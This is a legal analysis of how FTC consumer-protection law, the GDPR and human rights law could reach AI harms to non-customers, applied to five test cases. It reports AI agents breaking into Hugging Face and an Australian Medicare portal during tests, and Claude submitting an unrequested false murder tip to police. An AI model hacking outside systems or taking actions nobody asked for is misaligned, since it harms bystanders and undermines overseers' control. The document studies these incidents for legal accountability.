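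So far nobody has stolen or misused the model. Suppose experts estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a theft will lead to 100,000 deaths, the same risk as the careless company described earlier. Better security would remove most of this risk, but would cost money and slow the research. The developer's staff may be the only people who know how weak the safeguards are, and outsiders may not even know the model exists.

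## How far can consumer-harm law reach those harms?

The FTC Act does not define "consumer", and courts have let the FTC protect many people who never dealt with the company it sued. But the FTC cannot bring an unfairness case unless the people harmed are consumers, because section 45(n) requires "substantial injury to consumers" and repeats the word in the other two parts of the unfairness test.

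### People who never dealt with the company

Neovi ran Qchex, a website where customers could create cheques and have them sent to anyone. Neovi did little to verify that a customer controlled the bank account a cheque drew on, so fraudsters typed in other people's account details. Between 2000 and 2006, Qchex users whom Neovi later cut off for fraud created nearly 155,000 cheques with a total face value of more than $402 million.

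In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated the account holders as injured consumers although they had never used Neovi's Qchex service, and even if their banks eventually gave the money back. Neovi blamed the fraudsters, but the judges replied that Neovi had itself created and delivered the cheques, and that an injury can have more than one cause.

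*FTC v. Accusearch* (2009) concerned a website that sold records of other people's telephone calls, which its researchers usually obtained by deceiving telephone companies. The victims were customers of the telephone companies, not of Accusearch. The trial judge found that some had suffered emotional harm from stalkers and others had paid to change their telephone service. The Tenth Circuit upheld the ruling and rejected the argument that a practice must break some other law before it can be unfair.

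In its stalkerware cases, the FTC acted for people whom a company's customers had targeted. It sued the seller of the spying program RemoteSpy in 2008, and in 2021 it banned the maker of SpyFone from the surveillance business. The SpyFone settlement also required the company to warn phone owners, who had bought nothing from it, that someone might have secretly installed the app.

All these victims were still consumers, because they had bank accounts, telephone contracts or phones. Nobody had to decide whether "consumers" includes a person injured purely as a member of the public, such as a cyclist hit by a delivery van. Under the FTC's 1980 statement, unwarranted health and safety risks count as injuries, which would help the cyclist. A court could still rule that the cyclist isn't covered because Congress wrote "consumers" rather than "persons".

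Organisations can be consumers too. In 2008 a federal judge in Illinois let the FTC sue on behalf of small businesses and religious groups, though these were customers that had leased telephone equipment. Victims need not be American, because since 2006 the FTC Act has also covered practices in foreign commerce that involve "material conduct occurring within the United States".

### Small losses and unlikely disasters

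The FTC can add up small losses to show substantial injury. The pest control company Orkin had promised about 207,000 customers a fixed annual fee and then raised it, collecting more than $7 million extra, or about $34 each. In 1988 the Eleventh Circuit agreed that this was a substantial injury. The AI shopping assistant that costs 50 million people €2 each would easily meet this requirement. The FTC would find it harder to show that shoppers could not have avoided the loss by comparing prices.

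The FTC can also act on rare injuries. In 1984 it ruled on International Harvester's tractors, which could spray hot fuel at a driver who loosened the fuel cap. About a dozen serious accidents had occurred among roughly 1.3 million tractors over some 40 years. The FTC found the company's failure to warn drivers unfair because the burns were severe and an adequate warning would have cost little.

The dangerous model in test case 5 has a much higher expected toll, ten deaths a year, but its risks are linked in a way the tractors' were not. With more than a million tractors in use, someone was almost certain to get burned eventually, just as some identity theft was almost certain after the Equifax breach. In test case 5, there is a 0.01% chance each year that 100,000 people die, and otherwise nobody does.

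Such an injury is hard to call "likely" in the ordinary sense. The FTC's older phrase, "a significant risk of concrete harm", fits better, because the size of the possible harm can make a risk significant. If courts judged likelihood and severity together, test case 5 would pass. But the statute attaches "likely" to the injury itself, and the judges who suspended the LabMD order in 2016 refused to read that word as covering a low probability. Consumer-harm law therefore handles many small independent risks better than one large shared risk, even when the expected harm is the same.

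### False claims about safety

A deception case can sometimes avoid these problems, because the FTC needs to show only that a customer was misled, even if the danger falls on someone else. Volkswagen sold "clean diesel" cars with software that turned on full pollution controls only during emissions tests. Most of the people who breathed the exhaust did not own a Volkswagen. The FTC sued in 2016 over the advertising, and a settlement that year provided up to $10 billion for buyers and lessees. Money to reduce pollution came from a separate claim under the Clean Air Act.

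A January 2025 FTC staff post on AI lists a similar case against Evolv, which sold AI-enabled security scanners to schools and other customers. If a scanner missed a knife, the people in danger were pupils, who were not Evolv's customers. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

An AI developer that falsely advertises its agents as safely contained could deceive its customers in the same way. The claim would have to matter to those customers, and it probably would to a business, which could face serious legal trouble if its agent broke into other companies' computers. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC can also enforce the safety commitments that leading AI companies made at the White House in September 2026. The FTC would still have to show that a broken commitment was likely to mislead consumers about something that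 mattered to them.

This indirect route does not work against a company that says nothing about a danger. In the tractor case, the FTC rejected the deception charge because a seller that merely fails to mention a danger has not necessarily created a false impression. The route also fails against a company that openly admits the danger. If a developer announced that its model might help someone build a weapon and that its security was poor, its customers would know what they were getting, but strangers would be no safer. A developer worried about deception cases might even publish less about its safety work.

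The FTC's July 2026 proposal on steered chatbot answers would make it harder for companies to avoid liability by promising nothing. If selling a chatbot implies that it aims for accuracy, selling an agent could imply that it will not hack strangers, since few customers would expect it to. But a company could again avoid liability by giving a prominent, honest warning.

### Responsibility for other people's misuse

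Many dangers from AI depend on what a user does with it. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for drafting customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the feature invented details the user had not supplied, and that some subscribers had produced thousands of reviews. Rytr accepted a consent order that barred it from offering the feature.

Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, dissented. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of a substantial and unavoidable injury, and that punishing a developer because others *could* misuse a tool with many uses stretches the agency's authority. He also warned that doing so could discourage innovation. At the end of 2025, the FTC under Ferguson cancelled the order. It concluded that the original case had not met the requirements of Section 5 and had placed an undue burden on AI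 innovation.

The dissent is fairly easy to reconcile with *Neovi*. Neovi had years of evidence that criminals were using its site, and it delivered the fraudulent cheques itself, whereas the complaint against Rytr relied mainly on what subscribers might do with the reviews. That distinction is reasonable for a writing tool, which people also use to write honest reviews, but less satisfactory for the most capable models. They have more legitimate uses than a review generator, which makes them easier to defend under Ferguson's reasoning, but a single misuse could do far more damage.

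Past incidents can also change what a developer knows. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), Derek Johnson of the news site CyberScoop quotes the lawyer Elimu Kajunju, who argues that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could plausibly claim not to have known they might. Kajunju was discussing criminal law, but his point also helps the FTC, because past incidents make it easier to show that another one is likely and that better precautions would be worth the cost.

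The FTC was cautious about addressing extreme risks even before Ferguson became chairman. Staff wrote in a January 2025 post, while Lina Khan still led the agency, that speculation about human extinction was "well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns", and focused on fraud, surveillance, discrimination and unsafe products. They also told developers to assess "downstream harm" before and after releasing a tool, so their advice extended beyond direct customers. The remark about extinction set priorities and is not a legal ruling, but it came from an FTC that used its powers more ambitiously than most of its predecessors.

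### A broader reading of unfairness

The legal scholar Luke Herrine wants the agency to use those powers even more ambitiously. His *Unfairness, Reconstructed* (2025) describes the approach that dominated from about 1980 as "consumer sovereignty". On this view, informed shoppers discipline companies by choosing among them, and the regulator mostly needs to make sure shoppers have accurate information. Herrine argues that real markets never work this way, because sellers have many kinds of power over buyers. He proposes an "antidomination" approach, in which the agency would use its authority over unfair practices to correct imbalances of power, with special attention to the most vulnerable consumers.

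Herrine's main evidence that regulators had already moved in this direction comes from the Biden administration. Regulators in those years treated discrimination, hidden fees and the sale of data about visits to sensitive places as unfair practices, and they extended unfairness protections to gig workers and small business borrowers. They also preferred bans and mandatory standards to disclosure requirements.

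Herrine's best example of societal harm is the 2007 financial crisis. Abusive mortgages injured borrowers and also helped destabilise the world economy, so stopping them earlier would have protected people who had no mortgage. An AI system that manipulates its users could likewise harm other people through them, for example by spreading false beliefs before an election. But Herrine's approach is about sellers dominating consumers, so it does not obviously cover an agent that breaks into a government website during an internal test, since that damage does not pass through any customer.

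Critics can reply that Congress restricted the FTC's authority over unfair practices after the agency used it broadly in the 1970s. A judge might also treat "domination" as a public policy argument, and public policy cannot be the main basis for a case. Herrine could answer that losing money or privacy to a more powerful seller is an injury in itself, and that the seller's power only explains why the consumer could not avoid it.

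That answer works for hidden fees, but broader uses have already met resistance in court. In 2023 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which applies an unfairness test nearly identical to the Federal Trade Commission's, could not treat discrimination as unfair without clearer authority from Congress. A broad reading that depends on who leads the Commission can also disappear when its leaders change, as the Rytr order did, and a different chairman could use the same broad power for other purposes.

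### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating the AI industry for dangers to consumers. It planned to demand information and testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, calls the investigation the first official American regulatory action on rogue AI agents. An FTC official told Reuters that Ferguson had concerns before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but that the intrusion made the matter more urgent.

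On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that they asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC cited its power over unfair or deceptive practices, and that a spokesperson described the subject as potential consumer protection violations. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency is at least considering a deception case, since it would need them to compare what the companies told customers with what their records show.

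In the most recent known step, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) adds that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, though the FTC did not name them. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design. By early December the FTC had not announced a case.

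At a Reuters event in September, Ferguson criticised companies for describing agents as if they were people, which he sees as a way to avoid liability. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He also suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in hacks.

This is less of a reversal than it may look, because both positions are consistent with holding whoever gives the instructions responsible. In Rytr, the customer would have used the tool to deceive people, and Ferguson did not want to punish the developer for that. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI was both the developer and the user. The dissent also objected to acting before anyone had shown an injury, whereas the 2026 intrusions had already happened.

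Ferguson's priorities have changed more than his legal theory. In April 2026 he told a Senate committee that the FTC should not "become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*). In the same testimony he called the agency a "law enforcer" and not "a general economic regulator", according to the summary *FTC oversight hearing* (2026). Six months later the FTC was demanding records on how two companies test and contain their most advanced models. But he still opposed new laws for the time being, and an investigation commits the agency to much less than a lawsuit does.

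The comparison with a tool also leaves out the hardest cases, in which an AI does something nobody asked it to do. Anthropic told Claude to invent example tasks, but nobody told it to send the police a false murder tip. If a customer gives an agent a harmless task and it hacks someone while doing it, Ferguson's principle does not settle whether the customer, the developer or both should pay. Criminal law offers little help. The main American hacking statute requires intent, and the law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an agent could do something criminal for a human "and yet no one could be liable", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. One of Section 5's main advantages here is that the FTC does not have to prove that a company intended any harm.

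### The tests applied to the five cases

The Hugging Face intrusion (test case 3) fits the unfairness test best. OpenAI's own models broke into the site, so the causal link is more direct than in *Neovi*, where criminals had misused the service. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair the damage. If the intruder took customers' data, those customers would resemble the telephone users in *Accusearch*. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face should have protected itself better, but a company can hardly be expected to anticipate another company's test. Testing a model's hacking skills has benefits, but they would not excuse weak containment if OpenAI could have obtained the same benefits with stronger barriers. The main doubt is whether a business that was not acting as OpenAI's customer counts as a consumer.

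That doubt is greater for the Medicare portal (test case 1). The FTC would have to treat a foreign government agency as a consumer, or show that Australians suffered a substantial injury even though no patient is known to have lost anything. Repair costs and lost trust are real harms, but a government bore the repair costs, and lost trust is hard to prove. The foreign location alone would not prevent a case if OpenAI ran or supervised the agent from the United States.

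In Philadelphia (test case 2), the website's filter stopped the false tip, so the FTC would have to show that injury was likely. One invented tip is weak evidence of a substantial injury. Thousands a week would make a stronger case, especially if police questioned innocent people. The family's distress would probably not count by itself under the 1980 statement, which ordinarily excludes emotional harm.

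The election case (test case 4) fits consumer-harm law least well. A changed vote is neither a financial loss nor a threat to health, and people are not acting as consumers when they vote. The manipulators also use the model for political speech, which the First Amendment protects strongly. Under Ferguson's reasoning in Rytr, the developer would not be responsible for its customers' campaign unless it had done more than sell them a general-purpose tool.

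The FTC's case against Cambridge Analytica shows how indirect the route would be. In 2019 the agency found that the company had deceived Facebook users by falsely telling them that its personality quiz app would not collect their names or other identifying information. The agency did not decide whether anyone had manipulated voters.

The poorly protected model (test case 5) would meet the last two elements of the unfairness test, because people cannot avoid a danger they have never heard of and better security would cost much less than the expected loss. The case would probably fail on the first element, because the FTC would have to show that substantial injury was likely. The FTC would also have to find out about the model.

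Deception depends on what the developer has told its customers, so the statements below are hypothetical.

| Test case | A false statement that could support a deception case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Medicare portal | "Our internal agents cannot reach outside systems" | Customers may not care about internal research |
| 2. Philadelphia police tip | "Our models never submit false information" | Police received the falsehood, not customers |
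| 3. Hugging Face | "We run hacking tests in sealed environments" | Showing that the claim affected customers' choices |
| 4. Election manipulation | "Our model refuses to run fake personas" | The manipulators got what they wanted; other customers must have cared |
| 5. Poorly protected model | None, because the developer promised nothing | There are no customers to mislead |

Even a successful case might recover little money, although *FTC oversight hearing* notes that Senator Maria Cantwell has reintroduced a bill to restore the FTC's power to recover it under Section 13(b). A consent order could help bystanders more than money would. If OpenAI or Anthropic had to isolate its tests and report intrusions promptly for 20 years, a case about its customers would also benefit people who had never used its products.

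### When only statistics can show the injury

State attorneys general have more options than the FTC. They can seek penalties for a first violation, and they can often sue to protect the health and welfare of their residents as a whole. Such suits matter when an AI system has clearly harmed many people but it is impossible to tell which ones.

Suppose a developer releases a model with poor safeguards, and the number of online fraud victims in one state rises from 50,000 to 60,000 a year. If the model caused the whole increase, the chance that it caused any one victim's loss is about 17%. A victim who sues must usually show that the model more likely than not caused the loss, so all 60,000 could lose their cases. The developer would then pay nothing for the 10,000 frauds its model caused, which at $5,000 each amount to $50 million in losses.

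A state could sue over the increase as a whole. The closest precedent is the tobacco litigation of the 1990s, when states sued cigarette companies for the cost of treating smokers. Florida passed a law that let it use statistics to prove those costs. Florida's Supreme Court upheld much of the law in 1996 but required the state to identify the patients so that the companies could contest individual cases. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years.

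The tobacco settlement shows what states can obtain when they act together, but it is weaker evidence of what a court would order. Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson by arguing that the company's opioid marketing was a public nuisance. The state's Supreme Court overturned the award in 2021, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of products. The link between cigarettes and lung cancer also rested on decades of research. A state suing an AI developer would have to separate the effect of one model from the effects of rival models, cheaper phone calls and other changes that year.

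A class action would not solve the problem by itself. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court let workers at a meat plant use average times from a sample to show how long they spent putting on protective gear, because each worker could have used the same sample in an individual lawsuit. The fraud victims cannot make that argument, because a 17% chance would not win any of their individual cases. Under *TransUnion*, every member of a federal class also needs a concrete injury to recover damages. People who lost money to fraud would meet that requirement, but it would be a serious obstacle for the 10 million voters in test case 4, each of whom had a one in 200 chance of having switched candidates.

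Some local laws let groups sue without finding an injured person. In Washington, D.C., a non-profit can bring a consumer protection case on behalf of the general public. The environmental group Earth Island Institute used this power to sue Coca-Cola, alleging that the company's sustainability claims misled consumers because its bottles were a major source of plastic pollution. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the D.C. Court of Appeals revived it in 2024. A similar group could challenge an AI company's public claims about safety without waiting for the FTC, but only if a court could find those claims misleading.

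## How far can rights-based law reach them?

If a driverless van films a cyclist, the GDPR protects the cyclist even if they never bought anything from the van's owner, because the footage is personal data. If the van hits the cyclist, data protection law doesn't cover the injury. Human rights law covers many more dangers, including threats to life, but it mostly binds governments and reaches companies only through them.

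### People who are nobody's customer

Ben, the employee whose typing might reveal Parkinson's disease, has much better protection under the GDPR than under Section 5. His employer would need a lawful basis for recording his typing. It would also need an exception for health data, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data are sensitive if they indirectly reveal a sensitive fact. Ben can object when his employer applies the pattern to him, even though it came from other people's records.

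The GDPR also imposes duties before anything has gone wrong. Article 32 requires security that matches the risk. Under Article 35, an organisation planning a high-risk use of personal data must first assess the dangers and decide how to reduce them. If the risk would remain high, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the data protection authority before starting, and the authority can forbid the plan.

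Articles 32 and 35 refer to risks to "the rights and freedoms of natural persons", which is wider than privacy. In 2017 guidance, the European authorities said these rights can include freedom of speech and freedom from discrimination. A company that wants to profile voters should therefore consider the effects on these rights as well as the risk that the profiles might leak.

### Where the GDPR stops

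These duties apply only when someone processes personal data. The GDPR does not cover anonymous statistics, information about companies or data about the dead. Krishnamurthy points out that it also excludes criminal investigations, foreign and security policy, and other activities beyond the scope of EU law.

This boundary has little to do with how dangerous an AI system is. Suppose two developers train equally dangerous models, either of which could help someone make a biological weapon. One developer used patient records it collected unlawfully, and the other used only scientific data about microbes. A data protection authority might order the first developer to erase its model but would have no such power over the second.

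### Claims without a named victim

When personal data are involved, someone other than the victim can sometimes bring the case. Article 80(1) lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to act for them, which Out-Law News describes as effectively an opt-in system. This does not help people who never learn that a company has used their data. Article 80(2) lets each EU country allow organisations to act without that authorisation.

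The main ruling on Article 80(2) concerned free games on Facebook. Users who started a game let its maker obtain their data and post in their name. The German consumer federation vzbv thought Facebook had not explained this properly and asked a court to stop the practice, without acting for any particular user. In *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited v Bundesverband der Verbraucherzentralen* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR permits such a case. According to the court's press release, *Consumer protection associations may bring representative actions against infringements of personal data* (2022), the association does not have to show that anyone's rights were infringed in a specific instance. It is enough that the processing could affect the rights of identifiable people.

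This deals with two of the three obstacles Smuha describes. Nobody has to spend hours pursuing a tiny loss, and users who are content with the bargain can't prevent others from challenging it. The knowledge gap is harder to close, because an association can read a company's published terms but can't inspect its internal records.

Article 80(2) has other limits. Countries need not adopt it, and an association acting without authorisation cannot claim compensation under it. Litigation can also be slow. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for vzbv in March 2025, more than ten years after a Berlin court first decided the case.

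### Governments' duty to protect people from each other

Human rights treaties are agreements between states, so a person who relies on one normally has a claim against a government. But governments must also protect people's rights from violations by others. The UN committee that oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has said that states must protect privacy against interference by private people and companies, as Krishnamurthy notes.

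The European Court of Human Rights applies the same principle to threats to life. In 1993, two years after experts had warned the authorities, methane exploded at a rubbish tip beside a slum in Istanbul and killed 39 people. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the court held that Turkey had violated the right to life. It said that states must regulate dangerous activities, public or private, including their licensing, operation and security.

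This duty affects companies indirectly, when the state inspects them or requires them to obtain a licence. National courts can also use human rights to decide what a company owes other people. In 2024 a Dutch appeal court accepted that Shell has a duty of care to limit its carbon emissions, but found no basis for ordering a specific percentage cut.

The European Convention binds only the 46 members of the Council of Europe, and many leading AI developers are American. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not generally require the government to protect people from private violence. The case concerned a four-year-old boy whose father beat him, causing permanent brain damage, after social workers had failed to remove him. The United States has joined the International Covenant, but on the condition that people cannot enforce it directly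 in American courts.

### Climate change, toxic waste and nuclear power

Two recent European rulings concern dangers to very large numbers of people. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered a complaint by four older women and an association with more than 2,000 members. They argued that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which brings more of the heatwaves that kill older people. The court found, by 16 votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, according to the court's press release, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024).

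The four women themselves lost. An individual claimant must be highly exposed to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for personal protection. The association only had to be lawfully established, exist to defend people against such threats, and be qualified to represent them. Sefkow-Werner (2025), in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*, contrasts the high threshold for individuals with these mostly formal criteria. The court wanted to keep its ban on the *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that anyone may bring in the public interest, but its approach comes close to letting associations bring one.

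*Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) concerned an area near Naples, home to about 2.9 million people, where criminal groups and businesses had dumped, buried and burned waste for decades. The court held that Italy had violated the right to life because it had known of a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk and had not dealt with it properly. Residents did not have to prove that the pollution had made them ill, and scientific uncertainty about its effect on any one person did not excuse the state. The court gave Italy two years to adopt a strategy, set up independent monitoring and publish information about the pollution.

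| | KlimaSeniorinnen | Cannavacciuolo |
|---|---|---|
| Right violated | Private and family life | Life |
| Individuals | Could not bring the claim | Could, if they lived in an officially affected municipality |
| Associations | Could bring the claim | Could not |

No court seems to have applied either ruling to AI, so applying them would mean arguing by analogy. The reasoning about risk in *Cannavacciuolo* applies fairly well. If a government knew that a developer's weak security could lead to mass deaths, it could hardly excuse itself because nobody could name the victims. But Italy had decades of physical evidence, whereas test case 5 rests on an estimate by experts.

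The rules on who can sue carry over less well to AI. The court let the Swiss association bring its case because of special features of climate change, such as the burden on future generations. Nine months later it refused to do the same for associations fighting toxic waste. It would therefore have to change its approach to accept a case from an association concerned about AI.

Individuals might also struggle to bring human rights claims over the risk of an AI disaster. In *Athanassoglou v. Switzerland* (2000), people living near a nuclear power station wanted a court to review its licence. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint because they had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a serious, specific and imminent danger. The danger from a possible AI disaster is even less specific, because it threatens everyone rather than only the people living near a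 particular site.

### Three mechanisms from environmental law

Smuha's solution is to depend less on individual victims. Someone in one city may not notice or care about pollution that harms people in another country, so environmental law lets others act. Smuha proposes adapting three of its mechanisms to AI:

- **Public oversight:** An authority checks that organisations meet set standards. Before adopting a system that could harm society, an organisation must publish an assessment of its effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as on individual rights. The public can comment on it.
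- **Public monitoring:** An independent body gathers evidence of AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency does for the environment. Something as abstract as the rule of law has to be split into parts that the body can measure.
- **Procedural rights for everyone:** An environmental treaty, the Aarhus Convention, gives the public rights to information, to a say in decisions and to a review in court. Smuha wants similar rights over public bodies' use of AI, without any need to show individual harm, and suggests exploring whether they could also cover some private systems.

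Only the third mechanism is rights-based in the usual sense. The others are public-risk regulation, which could exist without any theory of rights. Smuha still considers human rights relevant, since most of them also protect something society values. But they rarely correspond exactly to a societal harm, and people usually have to show individual harm to enforce them.

The comparison with pollution has limits, some of which Smuha acknowledges. Unlike an oil spill, a loss of trust in elections is not visible or easy to measure. Public comment is also vulnerable to AI, as with the 200,000 invented objections to a housing scheme.

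A right to see public bodies' records would not have exposed the Medicare breach sooner, because until September only OpenAI had the evidence. To do that, the right would have to cover the company's own records. Smuha accepts exceptions for business secrets, and a developer with weak security could also reasonably argue that publishing the details would help thieves.

### Can a regulator weigh one right against another?

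Critics object that lawyers can restate almost any social interest as a right. In the Philadelphia case, the victim's family has an interest in a proper investigation, and a neighbour whom the police wrongly suspect has a right to private life. In a similar case in Europe, the developer could invoke its own rights under the EU Charter, such as the freedom to conduct a business and the freedom of scientific research. The regulator would then have to weigh rights on both sides without a common unit for comparing them.

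The law professor Eric Posner made the related argument in *The Twilight of Human Rights Law* (2014) that human rights treaties contain so many vague rights that governments can defend very different policies as reasonable choices among them. In a 1988 case about interstate commerce, Justice Antonin Scalia compared weighing unlike interests to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

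Defenders of rights reply that courts have a method called proportionality. A court asks whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it would help achieve that aim, and whether something less intrusive would work as well. It asks whether the benefit justifies the burden only after answering those questions. The first three questions need evidence but no common unit for measuring benefits and burdens, and they can rule out many bad measures.

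For example, suppose a government responds to test case 4 by requiring developers to read every user's political conversations. That would seriously interfere with privacy and free speech. If developers could stop the fake personas by limiting how many accounts one customer can run, the measure would fail as unnecessary, and the court would not have to weigh privacy against the fairness of the election.

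The final weighing is more difficult. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy proposed giving each side three scores and multiplying them. The first score reflects how seriously a measure or a failure to act would affect a right, and the second reflects how important that right is in general. Each of these is 1, 2 or 4. The third reflects how reliable the evidence is, and is 1, ½ or ¼.

In test case 5, a judge might have to decide whether a rule requiring better security for the model is justified. The judge might score the right to life as 4 × 4 × ¼ = 4, because the harm would be extreme but the evidence is uncertain. The developer's freedom to conduct a business might score 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, so the rule would be justified. If the judge thought the burden on the developer was moderate instead of light, the score for freedom to conduct a business would double to 4 and the two sides would tie.

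Alexy's method usefully makes judges state their assumptions, but it handles unlikely disasters badly. The scale for seriousness stops at 4, so 100,000 deaths score no higher than one death. The method also has no separate score for probability, although a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 is a thousand times greater than one of 1 in 10 million. So although proportionality is good at rejecting badly designed rules, it gives little guidance on how much a developer should spend to prevent an improbable catastrophe. A cost-benefit test can take probability into account, though its result is only as reliable as the probability estimate.

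### Medicare under Australian privacy law

Australian privacy law protects "personal information", so test case 1 depends mainly on what the agent read. In September 2026 the Prime Minister said the government did not believe the agent had read any personal information, as White reports in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*. The data were aggregate statistics.

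The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), has accepted less thorough protection than that. According to an internal briefing (OAIC, 2025), it closed an inquiry into patient data because enough identifying detail had been removed that the data were no longer personal information. Statistics about whole groups are usually harder to link to any one patient, although a table showing a single case of a rare disease in a small town could still identify someone.

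If the agent had read patient records, the law would have offered several remedies. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, written before the Medicare breach became public, explains that organisations must take reasonable steps to protect the personal information they hold. Services Australia would therefore have had to defend its security. Patients could also have sued OpenAI for a serious invasion of privacy without proving damage, but they would have had to show that OpenAI acted intentionally or recklessly. The law firm doubts that an individual could obtain the evidence.

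The OAIC has not announced any action against OpenAI, and none of the releases in its *Media centre* from 7 August to 3 December 2026 mentions the company or the breach, though the regulator may have made inquiries it has not published. Its Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, plans to spend less effort on individual complaints and more on problems with wider effects, according to iTnews' *Privacy watchdog to refocus on "systemic harms and market practices"*. This approach would suit a case with no individual victim, but the regulator would still need evidence that personal information was involved.

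Australia has mostly responded outside privacy law. Its national cyber security agency is investigating, and an inquiry was to examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime, as Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports. Sparke Helmore warns that prosecutors would have to prove that a person intended the unauthorised access, which is difficult when a model acts on its own. According to Information Age, the breach also strengthened the government's case for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027.

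### The other four cases

The GDPR probably did not govern the Philadelphia and Hugging Face incidents, though the same events could happen in Europe. The regulation generally covers a company's activities outside the EU only if the company offers something to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour.

The GDPR would largely not apply to a European version of the false police tip (test case 2). The tip named nobody, and the GDPR does not protect dead people, such as the murder victim. If the tip had described an identifiable neighbour, the GDPR would have protected the neighbour much as it protects a person whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal. The GDPR also restricts the use of data about criminal offences.

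Human rights law would protect the investigation itself, because the right to life under the European Convention requires the state to investigate suspicious deaths effectively. If thousands of invented tips buried the real ones, a victim's family could argue that the police had to fix the system. This argument is by analogy, since the existing cases concern failures by the authorities themselves. One tip in a spam folder would not be enough. Any order would also be against the state, so the developer would have to change its model only if the state then required it to.

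The Hugging Face intrusion (test case 3) would be a strong GDPR case if the internal datasets contained personal data. OpenAI would have no obvious lawful basis for taking them, and an authority could act without proving that anyone had misused the data. Hugging Face would have to notify the authority within 72 hours of discovering the breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put people at risk. That deadline is far shorter than the 29 days OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach after documenting it.

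If the intruder took no personal data, Hugging Face could not recover its repair costs under the GDPR. Companies have some human rights in Europe. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that officials had violated companies' rights by searching their offices without a judge's permission. Hugging Face's intruder was another company, so to bring a human rights claim, Hugging Face would have to argue that the state had failed to protect it. Ordinary laws against hacking and property damage would be more useful.

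The GDPR could stop part of the election campaign in test case 4. Political opinions are sensitive data, so the group would need voters' explicit consent or another exception before profiling them. If a data protection authority could find the group, it could order the profiling to stop without proving that any votes had changed. A developer that only sold the model would probably not be responsible for how its customer used the data. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the British data protection authority fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the pre-GDPR law that applied. The GDPR would not prohibit messages that use no personal data, even if many fake personas sent them.

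Human rights law can now apply directly to election interference, not only by analogy. In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), three former members of the British parliament complained that the government had not responded properly to Russian interference. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, but it accepted that the right to free elections may sometimes require states to act against hostile interference. It left governments wide discretion because such measures can also restrict free speech. The court said little about a small domestic group that buys a commercial model.

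A national court can also protect an election without identifying the voters who changed their minds. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, partly because of manipulation on social media. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned the following month that classified intelligence alone should not be enough to annul an election. Courts still need reliable evidence to use this power, because otherwise a government could use it to cancel a result it disliked.

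The poorly protected model (test case 5) is mostly outside the GDPR because the danger does not come from personal data. The one possible exception is if the model itself contained personal data from its training. Article 32 would then require the developer to protect the model from theft. But the authority would normally base the required level of security on the risk that someone might extract those data, and that level could be far too low for a model that helps people make weapons.

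The right to life fits this case much better, since *Öneryıldız* requires states to regulate dangerous activities before anyone dies. But under that ruling and *Cannavacciuolo*, a state is responsible for risks it knew or should have known about. The Turkish authorities had an expert report, and Italy had decades of visible pollution. If only the developer's staff know how weak the security is, the state has a good defence, unless it should have required developers to tell it.

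## Do the new AI laws rest on either foundation?

The new AI laws mostly rest on neither foundation. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most capable models to plan for large-scale harm and report certain incidents. These duties apply even if nobody's rights have been violated and no consumer has been harmed, so they are largely public-risk regulation. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, but with methods the EU developed to make machinery, toys and medical devices safe.

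### A product safety law that protects rights

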